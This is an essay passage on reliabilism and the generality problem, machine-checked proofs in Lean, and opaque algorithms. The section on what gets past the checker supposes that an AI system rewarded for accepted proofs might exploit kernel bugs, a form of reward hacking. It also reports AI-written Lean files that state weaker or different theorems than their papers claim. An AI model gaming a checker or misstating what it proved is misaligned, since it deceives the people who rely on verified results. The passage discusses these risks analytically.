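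Conee and Feldman accept this fact but deny that it singles out one function. When a pot of water boils at sea level, this is an instance of water boiling at that pressure, of water boiling, and of a liquid boiling. All three descriptions are physically real. Similarly, Smith's response to this leaf is an instance of her disposition to recognize maples and of her broader disposition to recognize trees.

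Alston also suggested using the most specific function, so that any difference in the inputs a person responds to makes a different type. This picks out a single type, but it counts some beliefs as justified that reliabilism was supposed to condemn. Suppose Jones has decided for no reason that nine is the magic number for elms. He counts the notches along the edge of a leaf, divides by six, gets nine and concludes that the tree is an elm. Only elm leaves happen to look exactly like this one, so whenever this exact look leads to this belief, the belief is true. On this proposal, Jones is as justified as a botanist.

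James Beebe proposed a more exact rule in 2004. Processes of the same type must solve the same problem, follow the same procedure and run on the same kind of cognitive system. These conditions alone don't exclude irrelevant details, since "identifying trees in this way on a Wednesday" satisfies them too. Beebe therefore added a statistical condition. A feature F is relevant within a type T if it changes the proportion of true beliefs:

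P(true | T and F) ≠ P(true | T)

One divides the process type by relevant features until further division makes no difference to reliability, then takes the broadest such type that contains the process. Good light presumably matters to identifying trees, so it belongs in the description, but the day of the week does not.

In *Is There a Statistical Solution to the Generality Problem?*, Dutant and Olsson (2013) prove that this rule either selects no type or makes reliability the same as truth. Suppose a type produces 90 true beliefs and 10 false ones. Being true is a feature of some of these beliefs, and the success rate among them is 100% rather than 90%, so the rule requires dividing the type. The same argument applies to any type that contains both true and false beliefs, so the rule can stop only at a type whose success rate is 100% or 0%. Every true belief would then be justified, including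 lucky guesses, and every false belief would be unjustified.

Ignoring small differences doesn't help. Suppose a feature counts only if it changes the success rate by at least 20 percentage points. In the example, the success rate for true beliefs differs from the rate for the whole type by only 10 points, but the rate for false beliefs differs by 90. For any threshold below 50 points, at least one of the two groups will always differ enough to count.

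A better repair is to forbid features that refer to the outcome. Wesley Salmon included such a restriction in the method for assigning probabilities to single events that Beebe adapted. But Dutant and Olsson describe a version of Smith who takes any tree with biggish leaves for a maple. Her method is bad, but it succeeds much more often near maples than elsewhere, and "near maples" doesn't obviously refer to whether her belief is true. If this feature is allowed, she may count as justified whenever she is near a maple. The more facts about the situation go into the type, the closer its success rate gets to the probability that this particular belief is true, which can be high even when the person has reasoned badly.

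They also point out that the rule can select two types at once. Suppose a method fails only when the light is poor and the object is far away. For a nearby object in good light, the types "in good light" and "at close range" are equally broad, and neither can be divided into cases with different success rates. This objection seems less serious, because the method must succeed in the cases the two types share exactly as often as it does in each type. Both types therefore have the same success rate and give the same verdict.

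Jack Lyons's 2019 proposal avoids the collapse into truth. He holds that two processes belong to the same type if they follow the same algorithm, or series of mental steps, with the same parameter values. A parameter is a factor that systematically changes how the mind processes its input. Whether the belief is true isn't a parameter, because it makes no difference to the processing. If a child multiplies numbers by adding them, she gets 2 × 2 right, but the same steps give wrong answers for almost every other pair of numbers, so her belief that 2 × 2 is 4 is unjustified. Lyons's rule seems to handle Jones's case as well, because counting notches and dividing by six would mislead him about most trees.

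This is the most promising of the psychological answers, but it requires the steps to have one correct description. Dutant and Olsson raise a similar doubt about Beebe. Smith could be identifying the species of this tree or finding out whether there are any maples nearby, and it isn't clear that psychologists would have to choose between these descriptions. Stephens, Tjøstheim and colleagues (2021), in *A Dynamical Perspective on the Generality Problem*, suggest investigating how a person's cognitive architecture and past experience together determine a process's type. On their approach, two people looking at the same tree could be using different types of process because they have learned different things.

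### Is it everyone's problem?

Some philosophers reply that others besides reliabilists need an answer to the generality problem. Matheson, in *Is there a well-founded solution to the generality problem?*, describes two forms of this reply: either evidentialists such as Conee and Feldman have the same problem, or they have a solution that reliabilists can copy.

In 2006, Juan Comesaña took up the idea of copying the evidentialists. They hold that a justified belief must be based on good evidence, so a juror who has heard convincing evidence of a defendant's guilt but believes in it purely out of prejudice isn't justified. Evidentialists therefore need a fact about what each belief is based on. Comesaña used this fact to define the relevant type of process as forming a belief that p on the basis of evidence E. For Smith, that means believing that there is a maple nearby on the basis of how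 its leaves look. The window and the day of the week don't matter, because she isn't relying on them.

The proposal is simple and principled, but it includes the belief's content in the process type, which causes trouble when that content couldn't be false. Anyone who believes a theorem because of a dream uses a process type that never produces a false belief. Matheson extends the objection to truths that could have been otherwise but never change, such as the law that gravity weakens with the square of distance. As with safety, one remedy is to also consider similar questions, which dreams would often answer wrongly. But this requires a measure of similarity, and choosing one is much like choosing how broad the type should be.

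Michael Bishop argued in 2010 that the generality problem affects every plausible theory of justification. Any such theory should allow people to justify a belief by pointing out that they reached it by a method with a good record. But they also reached it by many broader and narrower methods with different records, so they have to explain why this one should count. The friend in BonJour's example who has tested Norman's hunches has to explain this too, since Norman may do well with presidents and badly with attorneys general. So requiring someone to have checked a process doesn't avoid the generality problem.

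Evidentialists can hold that a person's total evidence determines which record is the best guide. If the friend knows only Norman's overall record, he should use that, but if he also has separate figures for presidents, he should use those. This seems right as advice, although it doesn't settle hard cases in which two narrow records conflict. A reliabilist can't simply adopt this answer, because a belief can be reliable or unreliable even when nobody has any evidence about the method's record.

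### How people classify processes

Mark Heller suggested in 1995 that the context of a conversation settles which type of process is relevant. People call cars and witnesses reliable without stating a rule, and they usually understand one another. *The Generality Problem Naturalized* (Olsson 2011) compares "reliable" to words like "you" and "tomorrow", whose reference also depends on context.

Conee and Feldman reply that someone who says "Smith knows there is a maple nearby" may have no process in mind, or may have the wrong one. Suppose Smith glimpses a bird in poor light and names its species. Jones, who is with her, thinks she relied on the glimpse and says she doesn't know what species it is. In fact, Smith recognized the bird's song. Whether she knows depends on how she identified the bird, so Jones's mistake about that is irrelevant.

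People may classify processes in the same way even if nobody mentions a type. Olsson (2016), in *A Naturalistic Approach to the Generality Problem*, bases this suggestion on research about how people name objects. In one experiment in *Basic Objects in Natural Categories* (Rosch et al., 1976), 90 students wrote down what each picture in a packet showed. A kitchen chair could be called "furniture", "chair" or "kitchen chair". Of the 1,618 names they gave, 1,595 (about 99%) were at the middle level, such as "chair". This hardly changed when the packet contained other chairs, which only a name like "kitchen chair" would have told apart. In another experiment, students took an average of 535 milliseconds to confirm a middle-level name, 591 for the broader name and 659 for the narrower one.

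(For trees, the level people prefer is "tree". The students even confused pictures of oaks and maples, so Smith is better at botany than most of them.)

Olsson explains this as a compromise between economy and usefulness. Calling something "furniture" gives little information about it, and calling it a "kitchen chair" adds little to "chair". He expects people to think of belief-forming processes at a similar level, as seeing, hearing or guessing. Jönsson (2013), in *A Reliabilism Built on Cognitive Convergence*, tested this in three experiments. In two, people freely named the processes, and the results supported the existence of a preferred level. In the third, judgments of the processes' reliability correlated very strongly with judgments about justification and knowledge. Olsson reports that for some of Jönsson's examples everyone chose the same type.

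These results are evidence that people share a way of assigning processes to types. They also explain why Goldman's original lists sounded so natural. But they are less useful when the type people ordinarily use is too broad. For example, most people would say that someone "sees" an alligator, even if that person would also have mistaken a crocodile for an alligator.

Goldman raised a related worry with Olsson, that the verdict on a process can change back and forth as the process is described more narrowly. Seeing is reliable, seeing someone who is partly hidden is often unreliable, and seeing someone when only their feet are hidden is reliable again. Olsson proposed starting with the narrowest type that people have distinguished, noting whether it is reliable, and then moving up to the broadest type that gives the same verdict. If only the feet are hidden, the type is "seeing". If the face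 is hidden, it is "seeing something partly hidden". This produces natural labels, but the verdict is already settled by the narrowest type. It therefore depends on which distinctions people have made, and experts often make finer ones in their own field than other people do. Olsson presents his account as a description of how people classify processes, and acknowledges that it doesn't establish which classification is correct when they disagree.

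### Which uses count, and when

Even after the process type is settled, its success rate depends on which of its uses one counts. Alston called a process type reliable if it would yield mostly true beliefs in a wide range of situations of the sort "we typically encounter". Conee and Feldman ask who "we" are, and whether perception during space travel would still be untypical if everyone travelled in space. People may also be unusually perceptive in emergencies, which are rare.

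Reliabilists seldom say over what period a process has to be reliable, and Matthew Frise argued in 2018 that every plausible period has implausible consequences. For example, fraud-detection software could once treat a sudden purchase of garden equipment as a useful sign that someone had stolen a card. That changed during the COVID-19 pandemic, when millions of people stuck at home took up gardening. Suppose a bank clerk believed one of the software's warnings in January 2020, before the change. If the software's whole lifetime counts, and the bank keeps using it for twenty unreliable years, then the clerk's belief was unjustified because of what happened later. If only the past counts, a clerk who believed a warning in April was still justified, because the software had worked well for years. A process that someone is using for the first time also has no past record to judge it by. If only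 the present moment counts, there may be just one use to consider.

A reliabilist can avoid some of these problems by considering how the process would perform if people used it many times in conditions like the present ones. That seems the best reply, but whether the process counts as reliable then depends on which conditions are similar enough.

Stefan Buijsman argues for a restriction of this kind by considering people who simply believe what an AI system tells them. He thinks such beliefs can be justified, but many of these systems are unreliable when judged over all possible inputs. In 2019 Michael Alcorn and colleagues tested an image classifier on vehicles in unusual positions. It misclassified 97% of the poses and took an overturned school bus for a snowplough. Any classifier that can answer only with the name of an object is also wrong about every image of random static, and such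 images vastly outnumber recognizable photographs.

Buijsman's other example is harder to dismiss than random static, which one could exclude because nobody feeds it to a classifier, since this example concerns ordinary use. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found that commercial systems for classifying faces by gender were about 99% accurate for light-skinned men, but as little as 65.3% accurate for dark-skinned women. A single accuracy figure for all faces would be misleading about both groups.

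Buijsman objects that the best accounts of types don't let us solve this problem by using narrower types, such as "believing the system about a light-skinned man". Whoever is in the picture, the user reads a label and believes it, and the software goes through the same steps. Lyons's rule therefore gives one type for all faces, and so does Comesaña's if the label is the user's only evidence. Beebe's rule would separate the faces into different types, but it would also divide those types further.

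Buijsman therefore keeps the broad type and restricts the cases. He counts only those in which the input resembles the actual input and the resulting belief has, or should have had, similar content. Because he includes cases where the belief should have had that content, the system's failures to notice something count against it. Restricting the cases in this way differs from counting only normal conditions, because the system may handle a normal face badly. He also requires that the reliability not be accidental, and suggests that training can ensure this.

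Buijsman's ranges are arithmetically the same as narrower types, since any restricted set of cases could be called a type. But types usually divide cases into separate groups, whereas his ranges are centred on the actual case and can overlap. His proposal also doesn't require any difference in the user's mind. The remaining difficulty is the size of the range. A very small range contains only the actual case, which again makes reliability the same as truth, and a very large one includes the snowploughs again. Buijsman says only that the range should be reasonably large, but not too large.

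### A camera by day and by night

Suppose a camera at the entrance to a car park labels each vehicle "car" or "van". Nadia, the guard, sits in a room without windows, sees only the label and believes it. The camera is right 99% of the time by day and 60% of the time by night, and it is equally accurate about cars and vans. Of every 10,000 vehicles, 9,500 arrive by day and 500 by night:

(9,500 × 0.99) + (500 × 0.60) = 9,405 + 300 = 9,705

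Overall, then, the camera is right about 97% of the time. At 2 a.m. it displays "van", and Nadia believes that a van has arrived. The answers give different figures for her belief:

| Answer | Cases that count | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Alston's most specific function | Believing "van" on seeing that label | 97% |
| Beebe's statistical rule | Night cases, then only the true or only the false ones | 60%, then 100% or 0% |
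| Lyons's algorithms and parameters | All cases in which Nadia takes the same mental steps | 97% |
| Comesaña's evidence, if Nadia relies only on the label | All cases with that label | 97% |
| Comesaña's evidence, if she also takes the darkness into account | Cases with that label in the dark | 60% |
| Ordinary classification | Reading a label off a screen | 97%, unless people treat night readings as a separate kind |
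| Buijsman's restricted range | Similar images, and so mostly night ones | About 60% |

Lyons's rule might have given a different result if Nadia had looked at the vehicle herself, because eyes and brains process dim scenes differently from bright ones. At dusk, Buijsman's range might contain equal numbers of daytime and night-time images, which would make the success rate 79.5%.

Suppose another car park has the same camera, but half of its vehicles arrive at night, so the overall success rate is 79.5% rather than 97%. If justification depended on the overall rate, a guard who believes the camera there at noon would be less justified than Nadia is at noon, although both cameras are right 99% of the time at that hour. But the number of vans that arrive after dark doesn't seem relevant to what anyone is justified in believing at midday. This favours Buijsman's answer, at least as a measure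 of how far one can trust a particular label.

But Nadia can't tell that it is night. She is doing what she does by day, and if the only figure she has heard is 97%, it would be harsh to criticize her. An evidentialist would say she is justified. Once she looks at a clock and remembers how badly the camera performs in the dark, she has a defeater, and all sides can agree that she should stop believing the label.

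If the maker specified that the camera was for daylight, a belief formed at night falls outside the plan and fails Plantinga's requirement of a suitable environment. If the maker intended it for use at all hours, the plan may not determine whether it must be reliable over all hours together or at each hour separately.

### Doing without a single answer

Dutant and Olsson note that reliabilists don't strictly need a unique type for each belief, only a group of types that are either all reliable or all unreliable. Smith is justified if what she did has a high success rate under every reasonable description. Reliabilists still need a reason to exclude the description "identifying a tree behind a solid obstruction", but Lyons's and Comesaña's rules both provide one, since the glass plays no part in her thinking or her evidence.

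Nadia's belief is different because its success rate depends on which of the reasonable candidate types we choose. Klemens Kappel has argued that no facts determine the relevant type and that reliabilists can accept this. Mark Wunderlich proposed giving each belief a list of success rates, one for each type, instead of a single number. Nadia's list would include 97% and 60%. The list is more informative than either figure alone, but to judge whether she is justified, we still have to decide how to combine the figures.

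Theories of knowledge may have less need for a single percentage than theories of justification do. Even if the vehicle really is a van, Nadia could easily have been wrong about it, so a defender of safety can deny that she knows it is a van without choosing between the two figures. But her belief looks much safer if daytime arrivals count as close situations than if only night-time ones do. Greco's view that abilities are relative to environments raises the same question about how large an environment is.

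Jönsson studied which types people find most natural. Further experiments could give people cases like Nadia's, in which the natural type and the narrower one have very different success rates, tell them both rates, and vary whether Nadia knows that it is dark. If people called her unjustified even when she couldn't know, that would suggest that they judge beliefs by similar cases and not by what goes on in the believer's mind. But this would only show which standard people use. Whether it is the right one depends on what the judgment is for. Nadia's employer, who wants to know whether she is doing her job properly, has reason to consider how she uses the camera in general. A driver who is about to tow the vehicle away because vans aren't allowed needs to know how often the camera is right at night.

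## Proofs found or checked by computer

How reliable a method has to be depends on what people want it for, and mathematicians want more than 99% reliability. They expect a proof, which shows that a statement follows from accepted starting points, but the people who write and read proofs make mistakes. If a proof has 5,000 steps and its author has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of making a mistake at each step, the chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.9999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 39%. David Hume remarked in 1739 that mathematicians trust a new proof more each time they go over it, and still more once their friends approve of it. A reliabilist can say that they are right to trust it more, because each check makes the whole process more reliable.

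### The four-colour theorem

*An Update on the Four-Color Theorem*, by Thomas, recounts that in 1852 Francis Guthrie noticed that four colours were enough to colour the counties of England so that neighbouring counties had different colours. He asked his brother Frederick whether this was true of every map. Proofs appeared in 1879 and 1880, but both turned out to be wrong. According to Scientific American's *How a Doodler's Problem Sparked a Controversy in Math*, the problem seemed settled for eleven years, until Percy Heawood found a flaw in the first proof.

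Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four colour theorem in 1976. Suppose that some maps need five colours, and take the smallest such map. Appel and Haken listed more than 1,400 arrangements of countries and showed that this map would have to contain at least one of them. A computer then showed that it couldn't contain any. In each case one could replace the arrangement with something smaller, colour the resulting map with four colours, and turn this into a four-colouring of the original. So no map needs five colours. The computer took over a thousand hours, and nobody could check its work by hand.

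In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that Appel and Haken's proof changed what mathematicians mean by a proof. Proofs had been convincing, translatable into formal logic, and surveyable, meaning that a mathematician could check the whole argument. Appel and Haken's proof isn't surveyable. Tymoczko concluded that people know the theorem only a posteriori, or through experience, because they rely on the result of running a program. The lecture slides *Computers, mathematical proof, and the nature of the human mind* quote his view that this knowledge is subject to "the uncertainty of our instruments, computer and program".

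Tymoczko compared the computer to Simon, a Martian genius. Simon proves many theorems in the usual way, then starts announcing results whose proofs are too long to show anyone. The other Martians come to accept "Simon says" as a step in a proof. Tymoczko thought that an appeal to a computer has the same form, except that people have good evidence that computers are reliable. So he gave validation the role BonJour wanted it to have, but thought the resulting knowledge was no longer purely mathematical.

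Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker replied in 1980 that ordinary proofs contain calculations too. Someone who multiplies two long numbers on paper relies on the method being sound, on having followed it correctly, and on having copied down the right answer. We know only from experience how often people do this successfully. If such reliance makes the four-colour theorem empirical, much of traditional mathematics was already empirical before computers.

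Secco and Pereira (2017) connect the dispute with Wittgenstein's distinction between proofs and experiments. We accept whatever result an experiment gives, but if a multiplication comes out differently the second time, we say someone has miscalculated. Appel and Haken's program was meant to calculate in this sense, even though people had to read the answer off a machine. Detlefsen and Luker are right that using a computer doesn't introduce a new kind of error. But the computer's user, unlike someone who follows a short proof, doesn't see why the conclusion holds.

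### Kitcher on warrants

Philip Kitcher's *The Nature of Mathematical Knowledge* (1983) gives an account that resembles reliabilism. Kitcher used "warrant" for a process that produces a belief, whereas Plantinga uses it for a quality of a belief. On Kitcher's account, someone knows that p if and only if p is true, they believe it, and a warrant produced the belief. He didn't say exactly which processes are warrants.

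He did say what would make one a priori, or independent of experience. Whatever experiences the person had had, as long as they were enough to grasp the concepts involved, the same type of process could have produced the belief, and if it had, the belief would have been warranted and true.

Following a proof doesn't meet this standard. Suppose Hanna works through Euclid's proof that there is no largest prime number. In another possible life she works through the same steps, but several eminent mathematicians mistakenly tell her that the proof contains a fallacy. In that life her reasoning would not warrant her belief, because their testimony would be a defeater. So her knowledge isn't a priori even in this life, where nobody has challenged her. On this definition, knowledge of the four-colour theorem is no more empirical than knowledge of Euclid's theorem.

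Kitcher's definition is arguably too strict. Hanna's belief isn't based on the experts' silence, just as Ines's belief that it had snowed wasn't based on nobody having told her that the snow was fake. It seems that Hanna's warrant can come entirely from reasoning even if experience could have taken it away, which would allow her a priori knowledge. This leaves open whether someone can get such knowledge from a machine.

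### Burge on computers as sources

Tyler Burge argued in "Computer Proof, Apriori Knowledge, and Other Minds" (1998) that a person can gain a priori knowledge of a theorem from a computer proof. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge* presents this as an extension of his work on learning from other people. He held that a person is entitled to accept what they understand someone to be presenting as true, unless they have stronger reasons not to. He reasoned that an intelligible message normally comes from a rational being, and that rational beings tend to get things right.

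A belief formed by hearing or reading a message could be a priori, even though hearing and reading take perception. Burge compares perception here to memory in a long deduction. Someone at step 40 has to remember step 3, but the memory only keeps that step available and isn't an extra premise. In a passage that Malmgren examines in *Is There A Priori Knowledge by Testimony?*, Burge says such a process "introduces no subject matter, constitutes no element in a justification". If perception merely passes on a theorem that the message's source knows a priori, the hearer can know it a priori too. The same may apply to a computer's output, which is also intelligible and depends on rational programmers.

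The comparison with memory is open to doubt. Someone who reads a theorem in a journal relies on sight to learn which theorem it is, so bad print gives them reason to doubt that they have the right one. Burge could answer that a faded memory of step 3 gives a similar reason for doubt. A bigger worry is that his entitlement is so easy to get. A faulty program prints results that are just as intelligible as a good program's, and on his view a user who knows nothing about either program is entitled to believe both. That may describe how people begin to trust a source, but it does little to help a mathematician decide whether to build years of work on a result.

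Duede and Davey (2024), in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, agree with Burge about Appel and Haken's proof, because the program behind it automated a kind of reasoning that mathematicians already used. They think modern AI models are different because nobody can follow how a large neural network gets from a question to an answer, so its users can't treat the answer as ordinary mathematical reasoning done by machine. But attaching a program that checks proofs as people do makes a priori knowledge possible again, even if no human could survey the proof.

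On this view the checker has to be well designed, but it doesn't matter where the proof came from. Proofs are unusual because a complete proof contains everything needed to check it. A thermometer reading doesn't show whether the thermometer is reliable, so people have to investigate the instrument. If Sam's brain lesion had made him write out a correct proof of a theorem, other people could learn the theorem from what he wrote.

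### How Lean checks a proof

The mathematician Thomas Hales wanted such a checker for one of his own proofs. In 1998 he completed a proof, partly by computer, of Kepler's conjecture about the densest way to pack spheres. After years of work, the referees said they were 99% certain it was correct but couldn't check all of it. Hales then led a project to write a formal proof, which spells out every step down to the basic rules of logic so that a computer can check it. As Hales (2026) reports in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, this took about 20 years of human work and 500,000 lines.

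A proof assistant is software that checks formal proofs. The one most popular with mathematicians is Lean, which Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013. Its users have built a shared library, Mathlib, with more than 100,000 definitions and nearly 300,000 theorems. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) says that no researcher can personally verify every result they rely on, and that Lean addresses this "trust bottleneck".

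A formal proof begins with a formal statement, which expresses the theorem in Lean's language using precise definitions. Lean treats a statement as a type and a proof as an object of that type, called a proof term. For example, "if p and q, then q and p" has this proof term:

fun h => ⟨h.2, h.1⟩

The term is a function that takes h, a proof of "p and q", and returns a proof of "q and p". It does this by putting the second part of h (a proof of q) before the first (a proof of p). If someone forgot to swap the parts, the function would return a proof of "p and q", and Lean would reject it because the types don't match. Terms for serious theorems are much longer, but Lean checks them in the same way.

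People rarely write these terms themselves. They write shorter instructions, which a large part of Lean turns into a term. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* points out that users can modify almost all of this process and even have it run their own code. The process doesn't have to be trustworthy, because a much smaller program, the kernel, checks the finished term. If the kernel and the rules it applies are sound, a mistake anywhere else can't make the kernel accept a false statement.

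Anyone who doubts Lean's kernel can check the proof term with a kernel that somebody else wrote, such as nanoda, which is written in Rust. They can also list the axioms that a proof uses. Most Lean proofs need at most three standard axioms, and the list shows whether the author has added an assumption or left a gap.

*A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) lists four checks for a Lean proof, which the mathematician Kevin Buzzard set out in November 2026. The formal statement must mean the same as the theorem in ordinary language, the code must compile, it must prove that statement and not some other, and it must not depend on a kernel bug. Software can help with the last three, but a kernel can't do the first because it can't compare a formal statement with what mathematicians mean by an English sentence.

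### What gets past the checker

Suppose an AI system writes a million candidate proofs and 5% of them are correct. A checker accepts all the correct ones and, because of a rare bug, one false proof in a million. It will accept 50,000 correct proofs and, on average, 0.95 of the 950,000 false ones. The proportion of accepted proofs that are false is therefore:

0.95 / (50,000 + 0.95) ≈ 0.000019

That is about two in 100,000. The system is wrong 95% of the time, but someone who believes only what the checker accepts is almost never wrong about the formal statements. A reliabilist counts the check as part of this person's process, so the system's poor record doesn't stop their beliefs from being justified.

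Now suppose that 2% of the formal statements misstate the theorem. Then about 2,000 in every 100,000 accepted proofs prove something other than what people think, a thousand times the number of false proofs accepted because of the bug. A second checker with the same error rate and independent bugs would reduce the false proofs to about two in 100 billion, but it wouldn't catch any of the misstatements.

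The actual rate of misstatements can be much higher than 2%. In October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of AI-written papers on open problems. A few days later, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) noted in *On mass-produced math* that 42% of the 372 results came with a complete Lean proof, but that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. According to Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026), about 38 of 290 machine-checked files (13%) did not state the theorem that their paper claimed. Believing a formal statement because Lean has accepted its proof is extremely reliable, but believing a paper's main theorem because a Lean file comes with it is less so, since only about 87% of these files stated that theorem.

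The system's own success rate can matter too. If only one candidate in a million were correct, about half of the proofs the checker accepted would be wrong. The same calculation applies to the doctor testing for a rare condition.

Kernel bugs do occur. In 2020 Matthieu Sozeau and colleagues reported that people had found an average of one critical bug a year in Coq, an older proof assistant now called Rocq. A critical bug could allow a proof of a false statement. Exploiting one usually takes a contrived construction, so a mathematician is unlikely to do it by accident. An AI system rewarded for getting proofs accepted might do it much more often. In his slides *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI*, de Moura warns that such systems "will exploit every shortcut". If one false candidate in 1,000 exploited a bug, about 950 would get through alongside the 50,000 correct proofs. Almost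 2% of accepted proofs would then be false, so a second kernel would be well worth running.

Even independent kernels apply the same logical rules, so if those rules contained a contradiction, all the kernels could accept a proof of a false statement. Hales cites a 1997 paper by Benjamin Werner that offers some reassurance. It showed that a close relative of Lean's logic can be translated into standard set theory with some additional axioms about very large sets, so a contradiction in that logic would also produce one in the extended set theory. Most mathematicians would be very surprised by such a contradiction, but nobody can rule it out without assuming a theory at least as strong.

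### Machine-checked proofs of 2026

On 18 October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which is roughly that waves can focus very sharply only for brief moments. The conjecture had been open since 1991 and implies the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. The models translated the proof into Lean the next day, and OpenAI published both versions on 26 October in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*.

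Someone who believed the theorem on the 18th because a model had produced a proof was using a far less reliable process than someone who believed it on the 19th because Lean had accepted one, even though the proof was no more correct on the 19th. A thermometer's certificate gives evidence about its readings in general, but Lean checks each proof separately, so the check is also part of the process that leads to the belief. A reliabilist can therefore explain why checking matters without requiring every believer to have seen the results.

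The same OpenAI release contained a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that solving a standard type of logical puzzle takes exponentially long in the worst case. Anthropic announced a disproof on the same day. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Lean file proves a weaker theorem than the one it announced. Anthropic compared its Lean proof with the printed version using other copies of the AI models that had written the proof. The comparison was worth making, but copies of a model may well misread a definition in the same way.

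A month later, on 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. It was 17 million lines of Lean, with no version that people could read. The proof avoided the most common problem with formal statements. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had already described a formal version of the hypothesis in Mathlib, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit the proof. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports from his own checks that all 175,187 files compiled, the theorems used only the three standard axioms, Lean's kernel accepted every file, and nanoda found no errors in the 1,484,729 declarations behind the theorems.

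On 2 December Anthropic published a much shorter proof by Claude that settles the invariant subspace problem. An operator moves each vector in a space to another in a regular way, and a subspace is invariant if the operator never moves a vector out of it. The question was whether every bounded operator on an infinite-dimensional, separable complex Hilbert space has a closed invariant subspace other than the whole space and the one containing only zero. Claude constructed an operator that has none. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) describes an independent check of the proof's 3,753 lines of Lean.

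The auditors first confirmed that the formal statement was about Hilbert spaces. Per Enflo and Charles Read had found counterexamples in the broader class of Banach spaces in the 1980s, so a mistake in the definition could have meant that the proof only established a known result. Three separately written kernels accepted the proof. Unlike Roxanne when she tested her fuel gauge, the auditors also checked that their tests could fail. When they left out an axiom the proof needs, nanoda rejected the proof, and when they deleted the word "closed" from the theorem, the proof no longer worked.

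The counterexample also means that two 2023 preprints, one by Enflo, are mistaken, since they claimed to prove that every such operator has a closed invariant subspace.

A machine-checked theorem may cover only part of a paper's claims. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) describes six papers that OpenAI released in December about four-dimensional spheres with a non-standard smooth structure. Lean accepted a proof that one such sphere exists, which is enough to refute the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The papers also claim that infinitely many such spheres exist, but the accepted theorem doesn't cover that claim.

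### Knowing that a theorem is true and understanding why

Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT who ran many of the checks on the Riemann hypothesis, told NPR that neither he nor anyone else understands the proof, but that he was "more confident that this proof is correct than any proof I have ever encountered". On a reliabilist theory, he knows that the hypothesis is true. BonJour could agree, because Sutherland has excellent reasons to trust the process. A mathematician who has only heard that the checks succeeded is more like the nurse whose hospital has the thermometer's certificate.

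Yet Sutherland plainly lacks the understanding that mathematicians want. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranked three new results from most to least "digested", with a proof that people can read first and the Riemann hypothesis last. OpenAI called its October manuscripts "a form of raw research data" and asked outside experts to organize groups to understand them. *What Remains Human in Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026) cites the mathematician William Thurston's view that mathematics depends on creating and communicating understanding, not merely on producing formal arguments. The gap between proof and understanding is older than AI proofs, since Thomas wrote in 1998 that the four-colour theorem was still not fully understood.

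Someone can know what makes a theorem true and still not understand it, so understanding is not just more knowledge of this kind. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis repeats a construction m times. According to an outline by Rubinstein that Novaknown quotes, the gain grows in proportion to m while the losses grow with its square, and the right choice of m gives the exponent 1/2 that the hypothesis requires. A student could learn this sentence from a reliable teacher and know that it is true, yet only be able to repeat it.

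When the auditors deleted the word "closed" from the invariant subspace theorem, Lean rejected the proof. They learned from this that the proof needs the word, but not why. Starting with any nonzero vector x and repeatedly applying any operator gives a sequence of vectors, and all the finite sums of their multiples form an invariant subspace. This subspace can't be the whole space, because such sums never fill an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space. So without "closed", every operator has an invariant subspace of the required kind, and there could be no counterexample.

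Someone who follows this could have predicted the result of the test. They can also see that the argument doesn't settle the original problem, because the subspace may not be closed, and adding the missing limit points may produce the whole space. Sosa and Greco could call this an ability, and a reliabilist could measure how often it gives the right answers to new questions. Sutherland's checks, however reliable, give him no such ability for the Riemann hypothesis.

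## Algorithms whose workings cannot be followed

Unlike a Lean proof, the output of most algorithms doesn't contain what people need to check it. A climate simulation prints a temperature, for example, and a diagnostic system prints the name of a disease. Someone deciding whether to believe an output can look at how the algorithm produced it, or at other evidence that the algorithm is usually right. Philosophers of science disagree about which of these justifies the belief.

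### Epistemic opacity

The philosopher Paul Humphreys introduced the central term of this debate, "epistemically opaque". A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if and only if the person doesn't know every epistemically relevant element of it at that time. A program can therefore be opaque to its users but not to its programmer, and it can become opaque to the programmer too after a few years. A process is essentially opaque to a person if their nature makes it impossible for them to know all the relevant elements.

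Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, take the relevant elements to be the steps of a justification. A process is opaque to a person who can't access and check all these steps. Someone who knows a processor's circuits well could justify every step of a program that prints "hello world". But a person who checked one step per second would need almost 32,000 years for a trillion steps, which is a modest number for a large simulation.

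Julian Newman objected that well-designed software isn't opaque, because programmers divide it into modules that people can understand and correct separately. Durán and Formanek replied that good design also creates opacity, because designers deliberately hide details that matter at one level from people working at another. A programmer who displays a patient's haemoglobin level on a screen, for example, doesn't need to know how the machine stores the number.

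Humphreys thought the problem came from the speed of computers, and that a computation would become transparent if it ran slowly enough for a person to examine each step. This seems right about many simulations, because scientists wrote their equations and understand them. It is less convincing for machine learning, in which a program adjusts its own numerical settings to fit examples. A person could spend 32,000 years checking every multiplication in a trained network and still not know why it classifies one mole as malignant and another as harmless.

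### The case for transparency

Durán (2026), in *Beyond Transparency*, opposes the view that the way to deal with opaque algorithms is to make them transparent. As Durán states this view, a person is justified in believing an output if and only if the path that led to it has come to light, directly or indirectly, and the person has reasons to think that this really was the path. The view is attractive because people who could see how an algorithm reached an output would have a reason to believe that particular output, and not just a record of past successes.

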